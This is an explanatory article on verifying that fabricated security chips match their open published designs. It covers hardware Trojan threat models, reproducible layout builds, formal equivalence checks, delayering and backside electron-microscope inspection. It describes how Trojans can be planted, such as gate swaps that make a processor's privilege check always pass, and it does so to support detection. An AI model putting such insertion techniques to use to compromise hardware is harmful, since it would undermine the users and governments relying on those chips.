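# Checking that manufactured security chips match their published open design

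## What has to match what?

Checking manufactured chips against their design is a branch of hardware security that exists because most firms that design chips do not own a factory. They send a drawing to a contract manufacturer, known as a foundry, and get back sealed chips. If a designer publishes the whole drawing, outsiders know what the chip should be, but they still do not know whether the foundry, or anyone else who handled the files or parts, built something different. In a security chip, which stores secret keys or decides which software may run, the difference could be a handful of components among millions.

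Researchers call a malicious change of this kind a hardware Trojan. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for a German government agency, defines it as an intentional and stealthy modification made anywhere in the supply chain. An unintentional change would be an ordinary manufacturing fault. A Trojan typically has a trigger, the event that activates it, and a payload, the harm it then does. When the study was written, nobody had confirmed a case outside the laboratory. The best-known allegation, about a Syrian radar that failed to warn of an air strike, is speculation. The lack of confirmed cases is less reassuring than it seems, because a company that found a Trojan in its products might well keep quiet about it. It also means that the evidence comes mostly from researchers who build Trojans themselves and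 then try to find them.

The problem is acute for two states that distrust each other's manufacturers. Suppose they agree to limit some kind of AI development and want hardware that checks compliance. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes adding such mechanisms to AI processors, with a fully open design that every party can audit. But whoever makes the chips will be under one government or the other. Today's secure processors assume an honest manufacturer, as *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out, and commercial buyers accept this. The American military buys from accredited suppliers where it can, according to a summary of official guidance by the chip company Rambus. Rival states are unlikely to have a list of suppliers that both accept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats hardware backdoors,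 which most security planning can ignore, as highly relevant between states, and finds it unclear what would give both sides confidence in every firm in the supply chain. That leaves examining the chips, but Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique for doing so is enough.

### From source code to sealed chip

Take a small circuit that decides whether a program may touch a region of memory. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1. *User* is 1 when an ordinary program is running rather than the operating system, and *reserved* is 1 when the region belongs to the operating system. *Write* is 1 when the program wants to change the contents, and *fixed* is 1 when nobody may change them. The rule is:

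allow = NOT ((user AND reserved) OR (write AND fixed))

A designer writes this as one line in a hardware description language such as Verilog. Code at this level, called register-transfer level (RTL), describes how data move between a chip's registers (its small storage elements) and what logic acts on them on the way. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, uses a four-input gate with this logic as its example. The line of code does not specify the gate's size or position, and it is the form a human auditor can read most easily.

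A program then translates the code into a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. This step is called logic synthesis. The gates come from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made gates and storage elements that the designer uses many times. For the access check, the program might use one combined and-or-invert cell, or two AND gates, an OR gate and an inverter. The logic is the same either way. The netlist therefore already depends on the chosen manufacturing process and the synthesis software, although it doesn't yet specify where the gates go on the chip.

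Placement and routing software gives each cell a location, draws the wires between cells and builds the clock tree, the branching network that delivers the timing signal to every part of the chip. Design houses usually also add scan chains, test wiring that links the registers so that testers can shift bit patterns in and read the results out. The result is a layout file in the GDSII format, which holds the polygons for each layer of the chip. In this file, the access check is a few small rectangles connected by lines. Most of the software that turns the design into this layout comes from two companies, Cadence and Synopsys, and is closed source.

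All of this requires the process design kit (PDK), which contains the factory's rules, layer definitions and cell libraries for one manufacturing process. Foundries usually keep these kits confidential because they reveal a lot about the process. Flashbots notes that the confidentiality agreements also cover layout files made with the kit. A chip can therefore have open source code even though its designer may not legally show the layout to anyone.

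Slides from the manufacturer GlobalFoundries describe how a foundry turns a layout into chips. The foundry first refines the shapes to match its tooling, so even an honest foundry changes the file a little. It then makes the masks, which are chrome lines on glass, or sends the data to a specialised mask house. It uses the masks to print the pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, layer by layer, with etching and cleaning in between. It tests the wafer, slices it into dies and puts each die in a package that connects it to pins and protects it from damage. Flashbots estimates that as many as ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery.

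### What an inspector would see

A die's transistors are at its front, under a stack of metal layers that carry the wiring. Vertical metal connections called vias join one layer to the next. The lowest metal layers mostly carry wiring within cells, while higher ones route signals between cells. The back of the die is plain silicon.

A chip's wiring lies in front of its cells, so an inspector who looks from the back reaches the cells first. The hardware designer Andrew Huang uses this in bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*. Silicon lets near-infrared light through, so a suitable camera can photograph the cells of an intact chip from behind if the back faces up on the circuit board. Electron microscopes also work from the back, once someone has removed the silicon in the way. In these electron microscope images, vias show up as bright spots, and *Hardware Trojans from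 Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) uses the pattern of spots as a fingerprint for each type of cell. Most types have their own pattern, but some share one.

Much of what the inspector sees performs no logic. Filler cells occupy the space between the logic cells, and some also serve as capacitors that steady the power supply. In Huang's pictures of a chip from a 130-nanometre process (the number labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean finer features), fillers take up most of the active area, because the wiring needs room and this limits how densely a designer can pack the gates. An attacker who wants to add gates would look first at the space the fillers occupy.

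### Three claims inside one

"This chip conforms to its published design" is really three claims, and each can fail while the other two hold:

- **Source to layout:** the layout file follows from the source code that people audited.
- **Layout to mask:** the masks follow from that layout file.
- **Mask to chip:** the chip in hand came from those masks.

The source-to-layout claim can be checked by comparing files, without a microscope. Anyone with the same source and tools can try to rebuild the layout and see whether the result is identical, and software can also test whether a netlist and its source code are logically equivalent. The physical methods are of little use unless this claim holds. If somebody corrupted the layout file before the auditors fixed it as their reference, a chip made from that file would still match it, however good the microscope.

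Outsiders seldom get to examine masks, so the evidence for the layout-to-mask claim is indirect and comes from the finished chip. Inspectors remove the chip's layers one at a time (delayering), photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which images surfaces at nanometre resolution, and compare the pictures with the layout file. They look for cells that someone has added, deleted or changed, which *EVHA* (2022) describes as the traces of a Trojan inserted during mask making or fabrication.

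Delayering also tests the mask-to-chip claim, but only for the chip it destroys. Inspectors can check chips meant for use by imaging them intact with infrared light or X-rays, testing them electrically, or drawing statistical conclusions from a random sample of the production lot. Electrical tests check all three claims at once. A wrong output proves that something went wrong somewhere between the source code and the pins, but a correct output is weaker evidence of a match because a chip with a dormant Trojan can also produce correct outputs.

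Every comparison needs a reference, and the literature uses two. A golden layout is the audited layout file. A golden chip is a physical chip that someone has already shown to be correct, which *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes as free of malicious modifications. Golden chips are difficult to obtain. Comparing chips with each other will expose one that differs from the rest, but Flashbots warns that all of them might carry the same Trojan, which the comparison would then miss. Someone must check a chip against the golden layout before calling it golden, and the most thorough check destroys the chip. Electrical measurements taken beforehand can still serve as a reference for the other chips, but that reference is only as reliable as the layout check.

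Checks can also be wrong. A false negative is an altered cell or chip that the check passes as correct, and a false positive is a sound one that it flags. False negatives are far more serious, because a single altered cell may be the entire attack. On a chip with a million cells, a method that wrongly flags one cell in a thousand leaves an analyst with about a thousand cells to examine by eye, which is tedious but feasible. Dorschel and colleagues therefore treat missed substitutions as the critical error and count false alarms as manual work.

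### Who might alter the chip

The weakest adversary alters the layout file in transit. As Dorschel and colleagues describe it, this person intercepts the file on its way to the foundry or breaks into the foundry's submission portal. The foundry then manufactures the altered layout exactly as received.

A factory insider is better placed to make the same kind of change, because one employee with access to intermediate files can do it alone, after any check on the submitted file.

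A wholly malicious factory can do almost anything. It can redraw large areas, or it can change a circuit without obviously changing its appearance by altering the doping, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves. Dorschel and colleagues say that no practical defence exists against an attacker without limits, and they restrict their attacker to exchanging one standard cell for another from the same library. It matters which attacker the researchers assumed, because a detection rate will not carry over to a stronger one.

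That restricted attacker can still do a great deal. Dorschel and colleagues changed the privilege check in Ibex, an openly published processor core. This check is similar to the access check above, but larger. They made it always come out true by replacing three gates in a 65-nanometre version and two in a 28-nanometre version, without changing the wiring. Any program could then use resources meant for the operating system. They showed this in layout files and simulation, without manufacturing the chips. In the toy circuit, replacing the inverter with a buffer, a gate that passes its input on unaltered, would make forbidden requests succeed and legitimate ones fail, and somebody would notice within minutes. A check that grants everything is much harder to notice, because well-behaved software runs as before.

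Someone who swaps chips after manufacture does not fit this ranking. They need access only to a parcel or a warehouse, not to the layout file or the foundry, and the defences there are poor. According to Huang, factories still authenticate components mainly by the markings on top and the finish of the package, and most anti-tamper tape can be bought by the roll on grey markets. The swapper could be a petty counterfeiter or an intelligence service with its own foundry, whose replacement chips could be as sophisticated as anything a malicious factory makes.

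Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, judge that the designer adds more to the threat of Trojan insertion than the manufacturer does. They score the threat at 10 when designer, integrator and manufacturer all collude, 8 without the manufacturer, and 6 without the designer. They say the scores are only a ranking. They reason that a designer knows which rare inputs would make a good trigger, whereas a manufacturer has to squeeze extra hardware into the layout, where inspectors can find it.

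Both parts of that reasoning are weak for a published design. The gate exchanges in Ibex add no hardware, and a manufacturer who can read the source code knows what the designer knows. Sisejkovic and colleagues separate Trojans that require reverse engineering of the target from cruder ones that do not, and they suggest that making reverse engineering harder may deter Trojans that depend on it. Publishing the design gives up that deterrent, and inspection has to make up for the loss.

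The US National Security Agency released a catalogue of threats to custom chips in August 2026, with 18 categories of compromise according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. In Rambus's summary, the accompanying guidance characterises threats by access, technology, investment, the value of the effect and how well the attacker can aim it. By those criteria, a modestly skilled interceptor with good access may be a more likely attacker than a malicious foundry, even though the foundry is more powerful.

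### Every chip, or only some

The number of altered chips often matters more to an inspector than the attacker's identity. The file tamperer, the insider and the malicious factory can all cause a mask-level change, which is present in every chip made from the same set of masks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks this kind of compromise, a backdoor across an entire production run, as the more serious threat from states. But carefully dissecting any one chip from the run can expose it, provided that the method can detect the change.

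A chip-level substitution affects only some of the chips in a lot. Someone can swap chips in a warehouse, or a foundry can produce a mixed lot itself. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a foundry that pays for a second set of masks and uses it for a small part of a batch, which makes sense whenever the attack is worth more than the masks cost. Good and bad chips then arrive mixed together, so dissecting a few does not show that the rest are good. The number of chips to dissect has to be calculated statistically. Under a treaty, an attacker may need only a few altered chips if they end up at the sites that matter.

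All of these threats arise after the design is finished, and most of the research assumes that the audited design is itself benign. Dorschel and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and exclude disloyal designers, subverted design software and malicious blocks bought from third parties. This is a large assumption, given where Rekhi and colleagues rank the designer. Open auditing of the source code has to justify it, because a chip that reproduces a malicious design will pass every physical comparison. But a source audit can't rule out subverted design software, which runs after the auditors have read the code, or malicious code in some third-party blocks, which arrive as finished layout with no source code to read. Both fall under the source-to-layout claim.

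## Can anyone rebuild the published layout from its source?

Software projects guard against tampering between source code and finished program by having volunteers compile the published code and compare the result, byte for byte, with the program that users download. A reproducible hardware build applies the same idea to chips, so anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets an identical layout file. An attacker who corrupted the layout before the auditors adopted it as their golden layout would then have to fool everyone who repeated the build.

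The hard part of rebuilding the layout is getting the same file twice. Comparing two files is easy with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. Two governments could each run the build on their own computers and read the resulting 64-character strings to each other over the telephone.

### Why two builds differ

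Open-source programs can now handle every step from source code to layout. Yosys turns the source code into a netlist, OpenROAD places the cells and routes the wires, and the layout editors Magic and KLayout write the GDSII file. The LibreLane toolchain runs such programs in the right order. Each step involves choices that the source code doesn't specify.

As the access check showed, synthesis can turn the same logic into different sets of gates, depending on the cell library, the target clock speed and how a particular version of Yosys trades off area against delay. Placement is even harder to reproduce. Nobody has a practical way to find the best positions for a million cells, so placement software starts from a rough arrangement and keeps improving it, often using random numbers. A different seed (the number that starts the random sequence) leads to a different arrangement, probably about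 as good. The router then draws wires between the placed cells, so earlier differences change the wiring too. When researchers changed only the names of a circuit's cells, such software produced layouts of widely varying quality.

The rebuilt layout can also depend on the computer used. EEJournal (2008) explained that if design software divides its work according to the number of processor cores, its result can depend on that number. Unlike a circuit simulator, which has only one right answer to find, a placement program has many acceptable ones, so an eight-core machine and a sixteen-core machine can produce different placements that are both acceptable.

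Builds can differ even when nothing of substance has changed between them. In *Non-determinism with OpenROAD*, a thread on the Yosys forum, a developer describes two runs of Microwatt, an open processor core, on the same computer with the same input. The logs diverged during synthesis, before OpenROAD had placed anything. Keeping the tool versions the same doesn't prevent this kind of difference, so someone has to find the bug that causes it.

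Timestamps are a smaller problem. The GDSII format has date fields for the whole file and for each cell. If a program fills them with the current time, two builds made a second apart will have different hashes even if every polygon is identical. KLayout's *API reference* lists an option that controls whether the program writes the current time into these fields, and FOSS EDA Tools' *change gds date* script overwrites the dates in a finished file.

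### How far pinned tools get

The general remedy is to treat everything that can affect the output as a fixed input: the source code, tool versions, cell library, timing constraints, seeds and number of threads. In *Reproducibility in open-source RISC-V HW flows*, Kourzanov and Anmol (2026) describe how to do this with Guix, a package manager that builds every program from a recorded recipe. They want each step to hash its dependencies, environment, recipe and output, so that engineers anywhere can get results that match bit for bit.

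Kourzanov and Anmol tried their approach on CVA6, an open processor core. Their package runs a standard set of test programs in five ways, from emulators to a cycle-accurate simulation of the core, and the build fails if any of the five reports contains an unexpected error. A successful build produces an empty package with a precise hash, which serves as evidence that the tests passed. This makes testing the design reproducible, but it doesn't involve placement or routing, which they leave to future work.

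Others have started to make the layout stages repeatable. *OpenLane 2* mentions Bazel-ORFS, an experiment that runs OpenROAD's flow under a build system made for sealed, repeatable builds. OpenROAD itself pins the versions of most of its external dependencies. Engineers' manual edits also need recording, because anyone rebuilding the final layout needs the results of those edits as well as the source code. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025), which compares open and commercial tools for particle physics chips, logs the tool and process kit versions and counts how often an engineer had to edit the constraints, scripts or floorplan and rerun placement and routing.

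If everyone downloads the same corrupted copy of a routing program, everyone gets the same corrupted layout, and the hashes still match. The tools therefore need reproducible builds too. Reproducible Builds' *klayout* shows that testers reproducibly rebuilt the KLayout package of Debian, a Linux distribution, in August 2025. Kourzanov and Anmol prefer Guix to its rivals partly because it can build its software from a very small trusted base. Even with reproducible builds, someone has to read the tools' public source code.

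### Open process kits

Outsiders can rebuild the layout only if they can get the process design kit. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* lists open kits for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, GlobalFoundries' 180-nanometre process and a 130-nanometre process at IHP, a German research institute with its own production line. All three are in use. The *FOSSCOMM 2026* page of Tiny Tapeout, a project that puts many people's small designs onto one shared chip, lists runs labelled SkyWater and IHP for 2025 and 2026, and GlobalFoundries for 2026.

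These kits can support large designs. *Insights from Basilisk* (2024) describes a chip with millions of gates that runs Linux and was produced with open tools on IHP's process. *elemrv open source risc v microcontroller*, a talk at the FOSDEM conference in 2026, presents a family of microcontrollers that are open from the design files to the layout file sent for manufacture. These processes are more than twenty years old and far too coarse for an AI processor, but they would probably suffice for a small separate chip that guards one.

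For some chips, the source, tools, process kit and layout are all public, but no one seems to have documented an outsider rebuilding a fabricated chip's layout bit for bit. Perhaps few people have tried, since a design team wants the best layout it can get before the deadline and has little use for reproducing it.

### Checking a layout without repeating it

Two builds may produce files with different bytes but the same polygons. Silicon Sprint AUC's *Module 4*, course material on open chip design, includes a routine test for this. Magic and KLayout each export the layout, and an XOR comparison flags any area covered in only one of the two files. Auditors could compare their rebuilt layout with the published one in the same way. The comparison ignores dates and the order of entries in the file, but it will flag nearly everything if the cells are in different places.

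If auditors cannot reproduce the published layout from its source, they have to compare logic instead of shapes. They first extract a netlist from the published layout, using a program that recognises the cells and follows the metal and vias to see which pins connect. A layout-versus-schematic (LVS) check, already a standard step before manufacture, then tests whether this netlist has the same components, connected in the same way, as the designer's published netlist. LVS does not test whether the designer's netlist does what the source code specifies, so the auditors also use a formal equivalence check, which compares what two circuits compute, regardless of which gates they use.

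Suppose someone has replaced the OR gate in the access check with an XOR gate, whose output is 1 only when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Call the published function F and the extracted one G:

F = NOT ((user AND reserved) OR (write AND fixed))

G = NOT ((user AND reserved) XOR (write AND fixed))

The checker forms D = F XOR G, which equals 1 wherever the two circuits disagree. It passes D to a solver, a program that either finds inputs for which D is 1 or proves that there are none. Here D is 1 for only one of the sixteen input combinations, the one in which all four inputs are 1. In that case, the altered circuit lets an ordinary program write to a region that is both reserved for the operating system and closed to changes. With four inputs, trying every combination would also find the disagreement. A hundred inputs have about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, too many to try, but a solver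 can often still settle the question because it works from the structure of the circuit.

If a circuit has registers, the checker pairs them up across the two versions and compares the logic between them piece by piece. Scan chains, which are wiring used for testing, complicate this because designers usually add them after writing the source code. Engineers usually get around the problem by assuming that test mode is off, but this leaves the test wiring unchecked. An auditor who distrusts the designer's tools should insist on a separate check of that wiring, since it reaches nearly every register on the chip.

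Equivalence checking is stronger than a rebuild in one respect, because it can expose a corrupted routing program that matching hashes would not reveal, provided that the checking tools are independent of the design tools. It checks only logic, however, so it would miss a layout that computes the right function and still leaks a secret key through its power consumption or contains a wire too thin to last.

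### A layout file as a puzzle

A public puzzle unintentionally provided some evidence of how practical extraction is for people outside the chip industry. *Can you reverse engineer an ASIC?*, published by the trading firm Jane Street in August 2026, gave readers the layout file of a small chip and some sample inputs and outputs, without a netlist or any signal names, and invited them to work out what the chip did. It checked solutions to Star Battle, a puzzle in which every row, column and region of a grid must hold two stars and no two stars may touch. Jane Street's *Results from the ASIC puzzle* reports about 400 submissions from more than 30 countries, with entrants including high school students and retirees.

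Jane Street had made the layout with LibreLane and SkyWater's open cell library, and their openness made it much easier to reverse engineer. Van Driel and Post identified the process from the cell names, as they recount in *Reverse engineering an ASIC*. The process's public documentation explained what each layer was and what each cell did. Ready-made LVS functions in Magic and KLayout could then recover the netlist. One entrant, Vladislav Shapovalov, wrote an extraction program from scratch and debugged it on a practice circuit, an adder for which Jane Street had supplied the source code, netlist and layout.

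An auditor has an easier task than these solvers, because the auditor already knows from the source code what the chip is for. But the solvers could trust their file, in which Jane Street had left the cell names to help them. An attacker could give a cell the name of one gate and the transistors of another, so an auditor must compare the shapes inside every type of cell with the official library. This is simple if the manufacturing process is open, but outsiders can't do it if the process is confidential.

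A mistake by another entrant, Alejandro Soto Franco, shows why formal checks are useful. Soto Franco's software model of the extracted circuit reproduced all the sample outputs, even though it set every tie-high cell, which should supply a constant 1, to 0. This disabled the rule against touching stars. Soto Franco found the error by comparing the model with a second simulator on other inputs. An equivalence check would have found it without anyone having to guess which inputs to try.

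### What stays closed in Baochip-1x

Most commercial chips offer far less to work with. Benini notes in *End-to-end Open Source Platforms in the era of Domain-Specific Design Automation* that open source code is quite common, but the physical design may depend on information about the manufacturing process. Besides the confidential cell library, these chips contain memory arrays and input/output blocks, which usually come from the foundry or a specialist supplier as finished pieces of layout called macros. Outsiders who extract a netlist can follow the wires only to the edge of a macro.

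Baochip-1x, a security chip that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes on a 22-nanometre process, is about as open as current commercial products get. Crossbar, a company, designed most of it. Andrew Huang, who developed the infrared inspection method, added the open-source processor cores and sells the chip under his own brand. His announcement, bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x*, describes it as "mostly-open". The source code for everything that can compute on data is on the code-sharing site GitHub. The closed parts include the framework of the internal bus (the shared connection that carries data between blocks), the electrical layer of the USB port, the clock generator, the voltage regulators and the input/output pads. The announcement offers no layout file, and without one outsiders cannot check a rebuild or extract a netlist.

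Outsiders can audit the source, and that has value. A reader who had looked through the code commented under the announcement that one of the encryption blocks seemed to use an outdated protection against attackers who measure a chip's electrical emissions. Huang had not reviewed that block but thought the criticism might well be right. Crossbar later published a response.

Huang defends the closed parts by comparing them to wires. Data that go in at one end should come out unchanged at the other, and anyone can test whether they do. He admits that this can't rule out a back door. The comparison also fits the bus slightly less well, because the bus decides where data go. A bus that sent an extra copy of a key somewhere after a rare sequence of inputs would pass any ordinary test. The same silicon contains a proprietary ARM processor for Crossbar's own version of the product. That processor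 is meant to be switched off in Baochip-1x, and a cautious buyer would want to confirm that it is. Infrared images can at least put an upper limit on the chip's working memory, according to bunnie studios' *Archive for the ‘open source’ Category*.

Huang settled for this for practical reasons. A full set of masks is expensive, and he had no investors. Crossbar let him put processors of his choice into unused space on its chip in exchange for advice on open-source strategy. He would prefer a completely open chip, but estimates that one able to compete on price may be more than a decade away. If he waited for it, programmers would keep writing software for ARM's closed designs in the meantime. Certification is another obstacle to a fully open chip, because large customers insist on certificates. As Huang understands the rules, a flaw counts for more if published source code makes it easier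 to find, so an open chip tends to score worse than a closed one with the same flaws.

Two governments could afford their own masks and write their own certification rules. The foundry's confidentiality terms would be harder to get around.

### Buterin's demand for blueprints

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote about this problem in a November 2026 essay. He was concerned about the chips in hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to people's cryptocurrency. According to *Ethereum's Co-Founder Takes On Crypto's Next Security Threat. Who Is Vitalik Buterin?* (Rivas, 2026), Buterin wants manufacturers to publish the layout files so that investigators can compare real chips with the design. His slogan is "Not your silicon, not your keys." He does not allege that anyone has tampered with existing wallets.

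An inspector needs the layout file to check a chip. A microscope shows cells and wires, and a great many different arrangements of them would carry out the same source code, so the code alone doesn't specify which arrangement the inspector should find.

Basis Desk's *Vitalik Buterin Details Open-Source Chip Design Stack* (2026), an AI-written summary of the essay, says that Buterin used an eight-bit multiplier, built with Yosys and OpenROAD for GlobalFoundries' 180-nanometre process, to illustrate the path from code to silicon. Anyone may publish a layout made for that process, but a company using a confidential design kit needs the foundry's permission, so Buterin's demand falls on foundries at least as much as on wallet makers. Two states might accept an unpublished layout if inspectors from both sides could examine it under a confidentiality agreement. The parties could publish its hash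 so that nobody could quietly replace the file later, but everyone else would have to trust the inspectors.

### What the factory changes

A rebuild proves nothing about the silicon. It ends with a file, and the factory does not make its masks from exactly that file.

One legitimate change is optical proximity correction. Factories print these patterns with light whose wavelength is often longer than the features are wide, so corners come out rounded and the ends of lines come out short. To make the printed chip match the layout, the factory distorts the shapes on the mask in advance, for example by widening the end of a line or adding small bumps at its corners. It may also add bars that are too narrow to print but sharpen the lines beside them. These changes make the mask look noticeably different from the layout.

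The other common change is dummy fill, unconnected patches of metal that factories place in empty spaces. They do this because they polish each layer flat before adding the next, and the polishing is uneven if some areas have much less metal than others. ZeptoBars' *TT04* (2024) shows photographs of a chip from a Tiny Tapeout run alongside its complete published layout file. On that chip, power lines and fill cover the top metal layer and hide most of what lies beneath.

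Fill is the easier of the two to deal with. Open tools can insert it during design, so it can be part of the published layout, and the designer can ask the factory not to add more. If the factory adds some anyway, a checker can subtract the published shapes from the final ones and test whether each remaining patch of metal touches nothing, as fill should. A patch that joins two wires is not fill.

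Optical correction takes more work to account for because it alters almost every edge. A checker who has the mask data can simulate how the masks would print and compare the predicted outlines with the published layout, allowing a small tolerance. Factories run similar simulations to catch their own mistakes. But the simulation needs an accurate model of the factory's optics and chemistry, which is usually confidential. The comparison would also miss alterations smaller than the tolerance.

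A foundry willing to share all this could still hand over one set of mask data and make the chip with another. To avoid relying on the foundry's honesty, the inspector can compare the finished chip with the published layout and check that the right cells are in the right places with the right connections. The exact outline of each shape doesn't have to match.

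## How is a chip taken apart and compared with its layout file?

Inspectors can compare a finished chip with its golden layout in two ways. In full delayering, they photograph all the wiring as well as the cells. In backside imaging, they remove the silicon from the back of the chip and photograph only the cell layer. Backside imaging takes days rather than months, but it leaves out nearly all of the wiring.

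The access-check circuit shows why the wiring matters. If an attacker puts an extra gate where the layout has a filler cell, both methods should reveal it. But the attacker could also leave every cell alone, cut the wire that brings in *user* and tie that input to 0 in the upper metal layers, and the chip would still look correct from behind. With that change, the circuit would treat every program as the operating system and let it into reserved memory.

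### Removing every layer

The inspector first dissolves the package in acid to free the die, then removes the die's layers one at a time by chemical etching, plasma etching or polishing. After each step, an electron microscope photographs the exposed surface in many small overlapping tiles, and software stitches the tiles into one large picture. Once the inspector reaches the transistors, other software traces the outlines in each picture as polygons and stacks the results into a new layout file, which records the chip as built.

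The inspector can compare the recovered file with the golden layout using XOR, setting aside the factory's dummy fill. The inspector can also extract a netlist and run the equivalence checks that auditors use on a published layout. Those checks would expose the rewired *user* input and show what the change does, which is hard to work out from an XOR's list of mismatched polygons.

In practice the difficulty is mostly mechanical. A metal layer is a fraction of a micrometre thick, while the die may be several millimetres across. Even slightly uneven polishing exposes the next layer on one side of the die while the previous layer still covers the other. Once a layer is gone, it can't be photographed. In *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues estimate that the process takes 50 to 100 chips and months of work, because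 a laboratory ruins many samples before it finds the right delayering recipe. A state that has ordered a whole production lot could spare a hundred chips.

Laboratories already do this kind of work for hire, often in patent disputes. Fraunhofer's *Detecting Chip-Level IP Infringement* (2026) describes a Munich institute that analyses chip layouts for companies that suspect a competitor of copying them. According to von Rekowski's *Patentstreit* (2026), the institute's researchers expose chips layer by layer, reconstruct the circuits down to the nanometre range, and look for signs of manipulation as well as copying. Looking for a Trojan requires an accurate reconstruction of the whole chip, whereas a single copied circuit may be enough to decide a patent case.

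### Turning photographs into polygons

A person can easily spot a metal wire in one of these photographs as a bright stripe. Software has more trouble because the images are noisy, etching leaves debris, and a brightness threshold that works in one corner of the die may fail in another. If the software reads a wire with a dark scratch across it as two wires, or two wires with a bright speck between them as one, the netlist changes.

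Researchers increasingly use machine learning for this step. In *DEEP-LENS*, Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026) trained a diffusion model, the kind of neural network used in many image generators, to turn noisy microscope pictures into clean drawings that look like a layout. They took a processor from a circuit board, used hydrofluoric acid to strip off all its wiring within minutes, and photographed the gate layer from the front in 1,296 small pictures. They trained the network on four fifths of the pictures and tested it on the rest. On the test pictures, the area shared by the network's shapes and the true shapes was about 91% of the total area they covered. The network also detected altered polygons with just over 91% accuracy.

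These are good scores for noisy pictures, but an inspector needs better ones. Accuracy counts missed changes and false alarms together, so it doesn't give the false-negative rate. A high overlap can also hide a broken connection, since a gap a few pixels wide barely affects the area. The pictures covered a square 156 micrometres on a side, about one five-hundredth of the die.

The metal layers, which that acid bath destroyed, need separate software. *A Real-World Metal-Layer SEM Image Dataset with Partial Labels* (Rothaug, Klix and colleagues, 2023) provides images of real chip wiring to accompany a method that learns without labelled examples, so nobody has to outline thousands of wires by hand first. Hardware security researchers in Bochum, Germany, have also published the code and trained models in emsec's *unsupervised-ic-sem-segmentation* repository. These resources help with one step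 of full delayering, but they do not measure how often the whole process, from acid bath to netlist, would catch a planted change.

### Photographing the cells from behind

An attacker who adds or replaces a logic gate normally has to change transistors. Vashistha and colleagues surveyed benchmark Trojans and found that most would alter the transistor layer. Their method, Trojan Scanner, therefore photographs only that layer. It does so from the back of the chip, because reaching the layer from the front would require separate etching steps for the metal, oxide and polysilicon (the material of the transistors' gates). They estimate that the method needs one chip and a few hours.

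Electrons cannot get through thick silicon, so Vashistha and colleagues suggest polishing the back of the die until only one or two micrometres are left, using a computer-controlled machine that keeps measuring the die's curvature and adjusting to it. The electron beam's voltage then determines how deep the image reaches. At 5 kilovolts, the image shows the active regions, which are the patches of silicon that form the transistors. At 10 kilovolts, it also shows some of the polysilicon and metal beyond them.

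The researchers tried the method on a smart card chip. They had no layout file, so they used slow, high-quality photographs as the reference. To imitate suspect chips, they took other photographs, some much more quickly and with more noise, and edited changes into them, such as a NAND gate turned into a NOR gate or an extra gate in an empty space. Their software aligned each pair of pictures, removed noise, and compared them window by window using an index called structural similarity. The index combines differences in average brightness, contrast and pattern. It equals 1 when two windows are identical, and low values mark places where something may have changed.

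The software marked the edited places, along with some false alarms where the faster pictures were noisy. Most of the false alarms were specks a few pixels wide, which a routine clean-up step could reduce. The result is encouraging, but the test was limited. Vashistha and colleagues show marked-up pictures but give no detection rate, and the reference and suspect pictures appear to come from the same chip. Pictures of two separate chips would also differ in how evenly the silicon was removed and where dust settled.

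The method misses a thinned power line, because the line is in the metal and does not appear in pictures of the active layer. Some designers also use camouflage cells, which make a NAND and a NOR gate look alike in the active layer and the lowest metal layer, so only the contacts between the two layers distinguish them. An honest foundry may also move or resize a cell to improve its yield, and the inspector will see a suspicious difference unless the foundry has reported the change.

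### Forty planted changes

The public baseline for this kind of inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2023. The industry already knew the techniques fairly well, but comprehensive public case studies were missing, as Walendy, e7p and Becker point out in *Unlocking Hardware Security*. Puschner's team examined four chips from 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes, containing 3,410,580 cells in total. A red team planted changes, and a blue team had to find them without knowing where they were.

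Thorben Moos, a member of the team, had designed the chips during a doctorate and so had both the chips and their layout files. Nobody can rearrange the gates in a finished chip, so Moos altered the layout files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. If the altered file has a NOR gate where the chip has a NAND gate, the mismatch is the same as if a factory had received the file and built the wrong gate.

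Each file contained ten changes at random positions. According to the dataset's public record, Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, four of the ten involved filler cells and six involved ordinary logic cells. In the filler cases, the file had a filler where the chip had a working gate, which imitates an attacker who adds gates in empty space. In the other six, the file had a different logic cell of the same size. (One slide from the team's talk has six additions and four replacements, but the results in the same slides agree with the dataset record.)

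To reach the cells, the blue team opened the back of each chip with a computer-controlled milling machine and dissolved the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide, a strong alkali. They then took several thousand pictures with an electron microscope. In these pictures, the vias are bright, the insulating trenches around the transistors are grey, and the silicon is dark.

Neighbouring pictures overlapped by 10%. Stitching software such as MIST, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the overlaps to work out where each picture belongs and produces a list of coordinates.

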